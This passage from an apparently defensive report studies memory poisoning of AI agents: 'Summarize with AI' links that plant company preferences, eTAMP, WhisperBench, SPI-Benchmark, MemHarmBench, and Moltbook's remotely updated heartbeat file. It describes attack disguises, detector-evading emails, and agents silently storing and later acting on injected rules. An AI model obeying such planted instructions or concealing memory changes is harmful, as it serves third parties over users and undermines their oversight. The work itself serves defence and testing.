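In April 2026, Google reported running into this problem when it searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection phrases. Most of the matches were in research papers, blog posts and security articles that discussed prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, and people reviewed the results. Some of the genuine instructions were benign, such as a publisher's request that AI summaries of its page include some relevant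 context.

### "Summarize with AI" links

The best evidence that businesses ask assistants to keep favouring them comes from Microsoft. In February 2026, its security researchers reported that they had reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. Microsoft calls the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning.

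Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their website or send a similar link by email. The link opens an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, which immediately runs a prompt contained in the web address. The prompt requests the advertised summary of an article, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. One planning service asked to be remembered as "the universal lead platform for event planning", and a financial blog asked to be the "go-to source" for its subject in future conversations.

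The most aggressive companies tried to put whole paragraphs of marketing copy, including product features, into memory. One of the 31 companies was a security vendor. One prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website. Microsoft also points out that if an assistant comes to trust a site that has comments or a forum, it may also trust what strangers post there.

Every case involved a real business, and none involved known criminals. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, chiefly CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for the buttons. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. Promoters call the tools an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a site to rank higher in search results. A marketing department that installs one of these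 tools may well not think of it as an attack.

The courier's profile reaches the model in a low-ranking tool response, but these prompts arrive through a link that puts the company's words into the box where the user types, so the model receives them as the user's own message. Training a model to disregard instructions in web pages does not help here, because the message carries no sign that somebody else wrote it. Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages as another way to get the same result, but the trend it observed used links. Clicking the link may also lead the assistant to retrieve further instructions, since many of the prompts send it to the company's page, which could contain them.

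Somebody who clicks "summarize" has asked only for a summary, even though they can see the whole prompt by hovering over the link or reading the input box. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) says the technique works because the assistant cannot distinguish a user's genuine preferences from those that a third party injected.

Microsoft illustrated the result with a fictional website, ProductivityHub. The Decoder reports that after a click, the assistant's list of memories had an entry under "Interests" that named ProductivityHub as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The assistant had stored ProductivityHub's request as a statement about the user. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes a similar process as "trust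 laundering", in which untrusted data is mixed with trusted data until the agent uses both in the same way.

Microsoft counted attempts to change memory, not successful changes. Fifty distinct prompts could have gone out in a few hundred emails or in millions, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Microsoft also says every prompt contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations". A search for attempts on memory would almost inevitably find such wording, and Microsoft's search queries for defenders rely on similar keywords, so a company that made the same request in subtler words might not appear in the count.

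### A product page that affects tasks on other websites

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) studies the retrieval route with an attack called eTAMP. In its example, a user asks a browser agent to buy a cover for a game controller. A seller has hidden instructions in a product page, and the agent stores a record of the whole shopping session in its memory. Days later, the user asks the agent to research games on Reddit. The agent retrieves the shopping record because the subject is similar, and posts a favourable review of the seller's product. Restricting the agent to one website at a time would not prevent this, because the user's second task requires access to Reddit.

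Zou and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated websites for shopping, classified advertisements and a discussion forum. They built about 280 pairs of tasks, each made up of a first task on one site and a second task on a similar subject on another. Each planted instruction stressed its own importance, set a condition such as being on a particular website, and directed the agent to open an address that would place an order or post a five-star review. One version told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. A second presented the address as a step needed to recover a failed session, an urgent form of the helpful-setup disguise. The third applied only if the agent was having difficulties, such as clicks that did nothing.

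They ran this last version both normally and with deliberate faults that cancelled 40% of clicks, reversed scrolling and scrambled typed text. The table gives the share of second tasks in which the agent opened the attacker's address.

| Model | Ignore instructions | Recovery step | If in difficulty, no faults | If in difficulty, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
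| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

In the second row, GPT-5.2 nearly always resisted the crude override but followed the recovery step in more than a fifth of trials. GPT-5-mini did not have this weakness, so a disguise that works on one model may fail on another, even one from the same company.

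Zou and colleagues interpret the jump in the last column as evidence that agents under stress are more susceptible to injected instructions. A simpler explanation for at least part of the jump is that the instruction applied only when the agent was in difficulty, and the faults put it in difficulty. The researchers also raised the step limit from 15 to 37 when the faults were on, which gave the agent more opportunities to follow the instruction. Results for the other two versions under the same faults would have helped to separate these explanations, but the main results don't include them.

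The agents were also not very capable, completing at most 18% of their tasks. In the main tests, the researchers supplied first-task records that already contained the instruction and assumed that the agent would retrieve them. The percentages therefore apply only once the text is in the later session's context, and a single product page is presumably less likely to cause an unwanted purchase. Saving the text is less of an obstacle in this design, because the memory keeps the raw record of each session. The attack also gave little warning, because the instruction took effect during the first task in fewer than 1% of trials in the models the researchers checked.

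### Memories that the agent does not mention

Personal agents such as OpenClaw often tell the user when they save a memory, but an attacker would prefer that they didn't. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) introduces WhisperBench, a benchmark that tests whether an attacker can plant a false memory without the agent telling the user. In each of its 108 cases, which use a real mail server, an attacker sends one email to an inbox that also contains harmless messages. The agent checks the inbox either at the user's request or on a schedule with nobody present. In a later session, the user asks an ordinary question whose answer the false memory could affect. An attack succeeds only if the agent stores the memory, does not reveal it in its reply, and later acts on it.

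When plainly asked to save something silently, the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored the memory in none of the 56 test cases. Grok 4.1 Fast stored it in 87.5% of them when it checked the inbox on a schedule.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model to write the emails, testing them on a simulated agent and giving higher scores to those that the agent both stored and did not mention. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, these emails achieved all three aims in 87.5% of scheduled runs and 75.0% of runs at the user's request. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's agent software were 71.4% and 48.2%. DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions, missed 91.6% of the emails. An agent that refuses every crude request in a security test may still accept a well-written one.

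Part of this success rate comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They started with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the harmful behaviour. The benchmark therefore can't show how often an arbitrary false memory would change what an agent does. The selection matters less for storage rates, which were still above 94% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw.

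The researchers also tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. On OpenClaw, the attack's complete success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4, and less sharply for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 48.2% to 23.2%. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6%, but it now usually revealed that something had happened. The user would still have to read the report and remove the memory, so this safeguard offers little protection when the agent checks the mail overnight and sends no message.

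### How common the attack is

The 31 companies in Microsoft's sample show that some legitimate businesses already try to plant preferences in assistants. Criminals seem to be further behind. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported in November that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, thinks attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and most demonstrations come from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, since the companies in its sample wanted recommendations and were not stealing money or data.

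Scans of the public web have found plenty of prompt injection but few clear requests for a lasting change. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Across this and two smaller sources, about a tenth of the injections were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review. The closest to a standing preference was a template that described a page as the authoritative source on its topic and included an instruction to cite it "in all discussions". It appeared 541 times, all on one website.

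They also tested the injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. None of these trials measured whether an agent saved anything for later.

The scans probably miss a good deal. Khodayari and colleagues started from 3,963 known phrases, mostly variants of "ignore previous instructions". trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that this method finds only what it searches for, and the researchers call their count a lower bound. The method would not have found the courier's profile, which never tells the assistant to ignore anything. Public archives also leave out private email and shared folders, where an office assistant does much of its reading.

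Google's scan found mainly pranks, experiments, search engine optimisation and attempts to deter AI crawlers, most of them unsophisticated. Detections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number. Unit 42 reported more serious cases in March 2026, including a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it, and pages that tried to trigger unauthorised payments. Unit 42's list of attackers' aims does not include lasting changes to an agent's memory.

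Companies with something to sell are therefore currently the most likely source of a disguised standing instruction. There is little evidence of criminal use, partly because nobody has looked very hard where it would appear. None of these measurements shows how many agents already have a rule their users did not choose.

### Questions for a reviewer

A person reviewing a passage, or designing a check for an agent to apply, can get a long way with three questions.

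**Who is speaking?** The speaker is whoever wrote the words, who may not be the person who delivered them. In a "Summarize with AI" prompt, the speaker is the company that wrote it, even though the prompt arrives as the user's message. In a forwarded email, the speaker is the original sender. If nobody can establish who wrote a line in a summary, the reviewer should treat it as an outsider's.

A reader can check whether a passage reaches beyond the present task by imagining that the task is finished and asking whether the passage would still direct the agent tomorrow. Words such as "usual", "preferred" and "already approved" often direct later behaviour without sounding like orders, and a request to follow a feed always directs it. Facts can also be useful tomorrow, so reaching beyond the present task is not enough reason to reject a passage.

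**Did the user ask for a rule?** A user who asks the assistant to read, compare or summarise a document has not authorised its author to set defaults. If the user asks the assistant to follow the document's conventions for one report, that permission covers only that report.

The table applies the questions to some of the cases above.

| Passage | Who is speaking | Beyond the present task? | Did the user ask for a rule? | What the agent should do |
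|---|---|---|---|---|
| "From now on, use X", typed by the office manager | The office manager | Yes | Yes | Save it |
| The same sentence on a supplier's page | The supplier | Yes | No | Leave it out of memory |
| A "Summarize with AI" prompt that includes a request to remember the company | The company | Yes | No, only for a summary | Summarise the page and save nothing |
| The directive at the top of Unit 42's article | Unit 42 | No | No | Use it as information about the article |
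| A supplier's opening hours | The supplier | Yes | No, but this is a fact | Save it, if useful, with its source |
| A setup step that adds a line to the instruction file | The guide's author | Yes | Only if the user wanted to configure the agent | Show the user the exact line and ask |

Shared documents are harder to judge. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to follow the office style guide from now on, but a contractor with editing rights has added a line naming a preferred printing firm. The employee did ask for a lasting rule, and the guide does belong to the office. Only the edit history would show that the contractor added the line, and the assistant may not have access to that history.

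## Deciding whether an agent may subscribe to a feed

Unlike the courier's alias, which stays the same after the assistant saves it, the firm's update feed can change after an employee has approved it. In October the feed might contain two notices about holiday opening hours, and the employee could reasonably see no harm in following it. But one look at the feed is weak evidence of what the assistant will read later, because the subscription covers whatever the firm publishes for as long as the job runs, as well as anything added by someone who breaks into its website or buys the company.

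The risk also depends on what the stored task asks the assistant to do with each update. If the task is to check the feed for price changes and report them, the assistant uses the feed only as a source of information. An instruction hidden in the feed is then an ordinary indirect prompt injection, which a well-trained model should disregard. If the task is to fetch the feed and follow its instructions, the publisher has authority over the assistant through the user's own task list. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool responses may not help much in this case, because a higher-ranking instruction tells the assistant to follow the ones in the feed.

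### How Moltbook's heartbeat works

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, is the best-known example of fetch-and-follow. It has posts, comments and votes like Reddit, and its members are mostly OpenClaw agents. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) quoted Moltbook's setup instructions in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*.

1. The user sent the agent a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's website, and asked it to follow the instructions there.
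2. The agent ran commands from that file, which downloaded four files to the user's machine, one of them called heartbeat.md. It then registered an account.
3. The agent added an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, its own list of recurring tasks. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, it was to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website "and follow it", then record the time.
4. OpenClaw woke the agent at regular intervals. OpenClaw sent the wake-up prompt as a user message, and by default it told the agent to follow HEARTBEAT.md "strictly".
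5. The agent reached the Moltbook entry, downloaded the current heartbeat.md and carried out its instructions, such as checking messages and reading new posts.

The agent had a local copy of heartbeat.md from the day it joined, but the recurring entry in the user's task list pointed to the version on the website. A careful user who read the local copy would therefore not have read the file the agent was going to follow. Moltbook's owner also did not need to disguise anything as a user's request, because the user's own task list already pointed to the owner's file.

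Willison warned of what would happen if the owner turned on the users or someone compromised the site. Within six weeks, Moltbook had a serious breach and a new owner. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million API keys, the secret codes that identify agents to the site, so anyone could impersonate any agent. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook. A stolen key lets someone post as an agent, which is a lesser power than rewriting heartbeat.md, but the sale did transfer control of that file. The entry in each subscriber's task list would have looked the same afterwards.

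### Four hours or 30 minutes

Published accounts disagree about how often agents visit Moltbook. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, from February, gives four hours, while Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* gives 30 minutes to four hours. They differ partly because two settings affected the timing. OpenClaw woke its agents every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for users who signed in through Anthropic. Moltbook's entry then set a minimum gap between visits, which was four hours in January, so an agent should have skipped Moltbook on most wake-ups.

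Moltbook later shortened the gap to 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (2026), an April study of the network, quotes a version of skill.md with that gap, and Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that Moltbook's documentation still recommended it in October. An agent's actual gap depends on which version it installed or last refreshed. It also depends on whether the model checks the recorded time correctly, because the gap is a sentence in a task list and no scheduler enforces it.

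According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, recurring checks are now ordinary scheduled jobs, and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. An upgrade tool imports supported content from the old file, archives a copy and removes the original. A Moltbook entry may therefore survive the upgrade after the file where an administrator would look for it is gone. The administrator should list every job, including disabled ones, and read both its prompt and its "scratch", a private note that OpenClaw adds to the context when the job runs and that the agent can edit during a run. New installations start with one general check every 30 minutes, and users can inspect, pause or remove jobs in OpenClaw's control panel.

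On 1 October, Moltbook reported that it had 2.92 million registered agents and had verified that 214,000 of them were linked to a person. Neither figure is the number of active agents. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, so a subscriber may be reading a lot of text from a few strangers.

### The Zenity Labs experiment

Anyone who can post on Moltbook can put text in front of its subscribers, even without control over heartbeat.md. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how researchers tried to find out how many agents would act on such a post. They wrote posts linking to their own website, which only recorded each visitor's internet address.

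Getting the posts seen was difficult because cryptocurrency spam filled the largest community and buried new posts within minutes, while the list of popular posts barely changed for weeks. Moltbook also suspended accounts that repeated a post. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the site's list of new posts, replaced one entry with their own draft, and tested it on agents running GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. The agents mostly ignored crude injections and skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. They responded better to stories that ended with an open question and to posts about agent configuration. The researchers then generated many variations, published them from several accounts, and used those accounts to upvote one another. One post had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers.

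In under a week, the website recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity Labs treats each address as an agent, but one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. People can read Moltbook too, and an address alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent followed the link. Zenity Labs is also inconsistent about the count, claiming over 1,000 agent endpoints in the write-up's summary but "hundreds" in its conclusion.

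We also can't calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents saw the posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents in a large Moltbook dataset, but their count covers a different period and includes agents that never saw the posts.

Opening a link is fairly normal for a forum reader, so the experiment is better evidence that posts reach agents than that agents obey them. Tenable's researcher joined Moltbook with accounts posing as agents and tried to get other members to run a command, with "minimal success", although some gave away information. Zenity Labs had to make its posts interesting to compete for attention. Whoever controls heartbeat.md doesn't need to, because every subscribed agent has a standing instruction to read the file and do as it says. Neither experiment tested how agents would respond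 to a harmful instruction in that file.

A post can also keep affecting an agent after the few minutes in which it is visible. Irregular, a security company, describes how an agent might copy a malicious post into HEARTBEAT.md, where it becomes a separate recurring task. Cancelling the Moltbook entry would not stop that task.

### Skills and tool descriptions that change after installation

A user can end up subscribed to a feed without agreeing to follow one. A model learns what a tool does and how to use it from the tool's description. If an outside company hosts the tool, it can usually rewrite that description after the user has approved the tool, and the agent will read the new version the next time the tool loads. The same problem arises with skills that fetch some of their instructions from a website.

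In one documented case, Moltbook's skill was changed after large numbers of agents had installed it. The change shortened the gap between visits, so agents would visit up to eight times as often. Agents didn't necessarily receive it at once, but the skill's files included an invitation to download them again at any time to see new features. The change probably cost most users little beyond the price of running the model more often, but a more harmful one could have reached them in the same way.

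Reviewing the package before installation would not have prevented this. In May, ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw skills, published *Moltbook* (2026), an automated audit of one copy. It found that the package contained only SKILL.md and that the scanner had not received the remote heartbeat.md. That copy still had the four-hour gap, while ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, an audit of another copy, quotes the 30-minute version. A reviewer could have checked every line of the first package without seeing the current interval or the instructions the agent would fetch.

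### The arithmetic of repetition

A small chance of failure on each fetch can become a large one over a week. Let $p$ be the chance that a single fetch leads the agent to do what the attacker wants, and $n$ the number of fetches. If the fetches are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An agent that fetches the feed every four hours makes 42 fetches a week. Assuming $p$ is 1%, the chance over a week is $1-0.99^{42}$, or about 34%. Fetching every 30 minutes makes 336 fetches a week and raises the chance to about 97%.

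The fetches are probably not independent, though. The same model often reads the same text again. On Moltbook, for example, popular posts sometimes stayed at the top of the list for more than 17 days. If the model ignored an instruction at eight o'clock, it will probably ignore it at noon. Successful attacks may also be concentrated in a short period. Suppose someone takes over a feed in one week out of every hundred, and the agent always obeys it during that week. Each fetch then has an average 1% chance of a successful attack, but the chance of at least one success in a given week is also 1%, not the 34% that independence would imply.

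If the fetches aren't independent, a 1% chance of a successful injection on each of 42 fetches could mean a weekly risk anywhere from 1% to 42%. The risk is 1% if the injections all succeed or all fail together, and 42% if no more than one ever succeeds in the same week. The 1% may also change, because attackers can watch which wording works and improve it, as Zenity Labs did with its posts, and a change to the underlying model can make every later fetch safer or more dangerous. The formula is useful for comparing schedules, but a weekly figure calculated from a single test of the agent would be far too precise.

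### What to allow

A program or an administrator has five main options, and can combine most of them.

| Choice | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the subscription | Nobody gets updates without asking for them | Injections in pages the agent reads for other tasks |
| Fetch the feed as data only | Work to build the restrictions, and fewer automatic actions | False information, and instructions in any free text the model reads |
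| Pin a reviewed version | A person must review each update, and the agent may use old material | Mistakes in the review, and anything the pinned file fetches |
| Require a signature | The publisher must sign updates, and the user must manage trusted keys | Harmful updates from the real publisher or from someone with its key |
| Set an expiry date | Someone must renew the subscription | Everything the agent reads before that date |

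Refusing to subscribe to the courier's feed is the sensible default. The office can look up prices when it has a parcel to send, and no courier needs to be able to give the assistant new instructions.

If the office wants regular price updates, it has to enforce data-only access by technical means, not just request it in the prompt. A conventional program could fetch the feed and pass on only a price and a date, in formats that can't hold an instruction. If the model has to read free text, the job can run without access to memory, settings or outgoing mail, which limits what an instruction in the feed could do.

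False information in a feed can mislead an agent even when the feed contains no instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, built a private copy of Moltbook and had OpenClaw agents read misleading posts during their background checks. Some posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, and others cited invented academic papers. When a moderator appeared to have written the post and every comment agreed with it, agents configured with a bold personality gave misleading answers in 61% of trials, compared with 17% for sceptical ones. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and an attacker with several accounts can easily fake that agreement.

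Saving the false claim prolonged its effect. When the user explicitly asked the agent to review the session and store useful findings, it saved the claim 91% of the time, and 76% of its answers in a later session were misleading. That share fell to 42% when the agent could search the web during the later task. The agent stored nothing unless asked to. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a January version of OpenClaw, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

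OpenClaw's standard check still runs in the agent's main conversation, so anything the agent reads during a check can affect a later answer to the user. Zhang and colleagues identified this shared conversation as the cause of the problem. In the version they tested, the chat window hid these checks by default, so the user might never have seen the post behind a bad recommendation. OpenClaw also lets a job start with a fresh context each time, which is better for any job that reads a stranger's feed.

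Pinning suits instructions better than news feeds, which are hardly worth pinning because people subscribe to them for updates. The program keeps the reviewed version with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and refuses any other version until someone reviews it. ClawHub recommends pinned or reviewed versions for recurring behaviour. The pin has to cover every file the agent follows. Pinning only Moltbook's skill.md would achieve little, because the agent would still fetch the live heartbeat.md. Even with both files pinned, the agent would still read new posts from strangers.

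A signature lets the program check that an update came, unaltered, from the holder of a particular key. This would stop an intruder who controlled Moltbook's web server but lacked the signing key. It would not have stopped Moltbook itself from shortening the gap between visits, and a new owner could acquire the key along with the company. A signature also doesn't show that an update is safe. Irregular favours signed skills and plugins but notes that agents can still cause harm when every tool they use is benign and correctly signed. Signatures are most useful when the publisher already has authority over the agent, as when an office's IT department issues rules to all its assistants, because a signature from someone without that authority, such as the courier, would prove only that they wrote the instruction.

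An expiry date works only if the scheduler enforces it, because an agent that follows a hostile feed might also follow an instruction to extend the subscription. Expiry mainly protects against forgotten jobs and publishers that change hands later. It does much less against a feed that is already hostile. At one fetch every four hours, a 30-day subscription allows 180 fetches. The chance of at least one success is then about 84%, again assuming a 1% chance per fetch and independent fetches. Expiry stops new text from arriving but doesn't remove anything the agent has already saved from the feed.

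## Testing whether an injected instruction survives into later sessions

A conventional prompt injection test lasts one session. The tester puts a hostile request in a web page, asks the agent to read the page, and records a pass if the agent finishes its work without obeying the request. The office assistant could pass this test by comparing the delivery prices correctly, and still send parcels to the wrong firm three weeks later because it had saved the courier's alias. A test for standing instructions needs at least two sessions, and the tester has to check what the agent stored between them.

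### Running the test

The tester should work on a copy of the agent with its own mailbox, files and accounts, since a successful attack will change them. It also helps to make up the name of the courier that the injected instruction tells the agent to recommend. A model might recommend a well-known firm even without the injection, but it is very unlikely to produce an invented name that it hasn't read somewhere.

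1. Write the rule into the notes file by hand, start a new session, and run the task that the rule should affect. If the assistant ignores a rule that is certainly there, choose a task that is more likely to bring it out.
2. Restore the clean copy and take a snapshot of everything in the inventory, including memories, instruction files, settings, contacts and scheduled jobs.
3. Put the request where the assistant would meet it in practice, and give the assistant a normal task, such as comparing delivery prices.
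4. End the session, wait for any background process to finish, and compare the persistent state with the snapshot.
5. Remove the page, any attachments and the conversation history, but keep everything the assistant stored.
6. Start a new session with a legitimate task. It should not name the attacker's choice or tell the assistant to consult its memory. Save the full context, the tool calls and the result.
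7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with the same page minus the request. This is the clean control.

Zhang and colleagues used the first step to choose the cases for WhisperBench. Testers who drop ineffective rules this way should report how many they dropped.

The wait in the fourth step matters because some agents, such as Codex CLI, write their memories in the background, so a snapshot taken the moment the session ends could miss the change. Comparing files shows what changed, but not whether any change contains the rule, which the agent may have paraphrased. Xie and colleagues had a rule-based program and a language model each make this kind of judgement, and a person settled the cases where the two disagreed.

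If the assistant can still open the supplier's page in the second session, it may read the request again, and the test will measure a new injection. The mail archive complicates the test because it is both a source of outside text and part of the persistent state. A tester can run the later session once with the original email deleted and once with it in place. The first run shows whether the assistant made its own copy of the rule, and the second shows the risk to an office that never deletes its mail.

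The tester also has to decide how much else to carry over. Wang and colleagues restored selected memory files into a fresh workspace for OpenClaw, but for Claude Code they kept all its stored state and opened a new conversation. Keeping everything is closer to normal use, but if the agent then follows the rule, the tester still has to find out which stored item the rule came from.

The clean control shows how often the assistant would have made the attacker's choice without the injection. I would add a second control, in which the office manager sets a rule directly and the tester checks that the assistant follows it in a later session. Without this control, an assistant whose memory has stopped working would appear to resist the injection.

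### The rate at each stage

Xie and colleagues define one rate for each stage after injection. Let $N_{\text{attempts}}$ be the number of trials, $N_{\text{written}}$ the number in which the agent stores the instruction, $N_{\text{incorporated}}$ the number in which a later session loads it, and $N_{\text{activated}}$ the number in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Then

$$r_W=\frac{N_{\text{written}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}},\qquad r_I=\frac{N_{\text{incorporated}}}{N_{\text{written}}},\qquad r_A=\frac{N_{\text{activated}}}{N_{\text{incorporated}}}.$$

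Multiplying the three rates cancels the middle terms and gives the end-to-end attack success rate:

$$r_W\times r_I\times r_A=\frac{N_{\text{activated}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}}.$$

Suppose the assistant stores the courier's alias in 60 of 100 trials, loads it in 45 of those 60, and books the firm in 30 of those 45. The write rate is 60%, the incorporation rate 75% and the activation rate about 67%. Someone could truthfully report that the attack worked in 30% of trials, that 50% of stored instructions took effect, or that the assistant followed about 67% of the instructions it loaded. The last two are conditional rates, which leave out trials that failed at an earlier stage. They help locate a weakness, but they don't give the chance that a page will take over the assistant.

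Even the end-to-end rate usually covers only one later task. Outside the test, an alias could take effect each time somebody sends a parcel, so a stored instruction that fails in the test session may still work later.

### SPI-Benchmark

Xie and colleagues tested three models on SPI-Benchmark, which has 162 cases set in online shopping, travel booking and portfolio management. Each trial starts in a fresh sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment. The researchers try to plant an instruction. They then discard the conversation but keep the stored files and memories, and submit a clean request in a new session.

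On average, the three models stored the instruction in 73.7% of trials. Later sessions loaded 69.2% of the stored instructions, and the models acted on 75.7% of those they loaded. All three steps succeeded in an average of 38.3% of trials.

MiniMax-M2.7's results for online shopping show how the stages combine:

$$0.963\times0.596\times0.710\approx0.41.$$

The attack succeeded in about 41% of trials. The largest loss was at incorporation, since later sessions failed to load about 40% of the stored instructions. Suppose a new safeguard cut the write rate to 20% and the other two rates stayed the same:

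$$0.20\times0.596\times0.710\approx0.08.$$

The attack would then succeed in about 8% of trials, even though the model would be just as likely to obey an instruction once it was in memory.

The other rates might not stay the same, because the instructions that get past a safeguard may differ from those it stops. SPI-Benchmark provides some evidence on this by comparing blunt commands with the same requests presented as business policy. Xie and colleagues conclude that the disguise works mainly by getting more instructions stored. GLM-5.1's results for preferences fit that conclusion, since the disguise raised the write rate from 18.5% to 81.5% and the end-to-end rate from 3.7% to 18.5%. But in GPT-5-mini's results for actions, the write rate hardly moved, from 59.3% to 63.0%, while the end-to-end rate rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. That rise is from three successes in 27 to seven, so it could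 be chance, but it is a reason to measure all the stages again after adding a safeguard.

The write rates also depend on how the instruction reached the agent. Xie and colleagues' threat model includes web pages and other outside content, but in their tests they submit the attacker's text to the agent as a query, so the agent receives it much as it would a request from its user. The courier's text arrives in a tool response, and developers train models not to obey instructions in tool responses, so 73.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often the office assistant would store the alias. The later rates depend less on the delivery, because by then the agent has only the stored text.

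#### Facts, actions and preferences

The end-to-end rate varied widely with the attacker's aim. Averaged over the three models, it was 77.8% for false facts, 30.8% for changes to the agent's actions and 6.2% for preferences. All three models acted on every false fact they loaded.

The low figure for preferences may understate what an attacker can do with a planted default. In these tests, the planted preference conflicted with explicit requirements in the user's later request, such as a budget, and the models usually followed the user. An employee who writes "send this with our usual courier" states no requirement that would rule out the attacker's chosen firm. An alias is also phrased as a fact about the office, so the result for false facts may be a better guide to it.

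The averages hide how differently the models fail.

| Model | Write | Incorporation | Activation | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 64.2% | 76.0% | 86.1% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.4% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.4% | 65.0% | 72.5% | 40.7% |

Of the three models, MiniMax-M2.7 stored the most instructions and GLM-5.1 stored the fewest. GLM-5.1 still had the highest end-to-end rate because it loaded and obeyed a larger share of what it stored. A tester who looked only at the memory files would have ranked it as the safest.

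GPT-5-mini's end-to-end rate was 20.4% in finance and 40.7% in travel. The difference seems to reflect a failure to look up the stored text more than the stronger safeguards in sensitive fields that Xie and colleagues suggest some models have. The write rate was lower in finance, at 63.0% against 81.5%, but the gap in incorporation was larger, at 44.1% against 77.3%. Once the instruction was in context, the model followed it slightly more often in finance. A different set of later tasks might remove finance's advantage.

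Instructions survived into later sessions more often in places that load automatically, such as an instruction file, than in places the agent has to search. This was true for all three models and supports testing the top of the inventory first.

### MemHarmBench

Wang and colleagues put the attacker's rule in material that the agent reads, which is closer to the courier's method. *MemHarmBench* has 288 cases, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 settings such as email, calendars, expense records and code repositories. The rule is in outside content in 192 cases. In the other 96, it is in the task instruction, attributed to a collaborator with few privileges. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, pairing each agent with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

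The first session makes the attack much easier. The user's task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which an employee who asks for a price comparison has not authorised. In one case, the agent has to reconcile an imported expense convention with existing records, adopt its rules and confirm that it has. If the rule doesn't appear in memory, the agent gets one follow-up message in the same session.

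The main results cover only trials in which the agent retained the rule. The appendix gives the retention counts, so readers can calculate a rate over all 576 trials of outside content for each pairing.

| Agent and model | Retained the rule | Adopted it, of those retained | Retained and adopted it, of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 480 (83.3%) | 360 (75.0%) | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 (75.0%) | 330 (76.4%) | 57.3% |
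| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 528 (91.7%) | 330 (62.5%) | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 (83.3%) | 285 (59.4%) | 49.5% |

The conditional rates make Claude Code look clearly safer than OpenClaw. With GPT-5, the gap is 12.5 percentage points among retained rules but only about five over all trials, because Claude Code retained more rules. The last column omits any trial in which the agent adopted a rule but the memory check missed it, because those trials had no second session.

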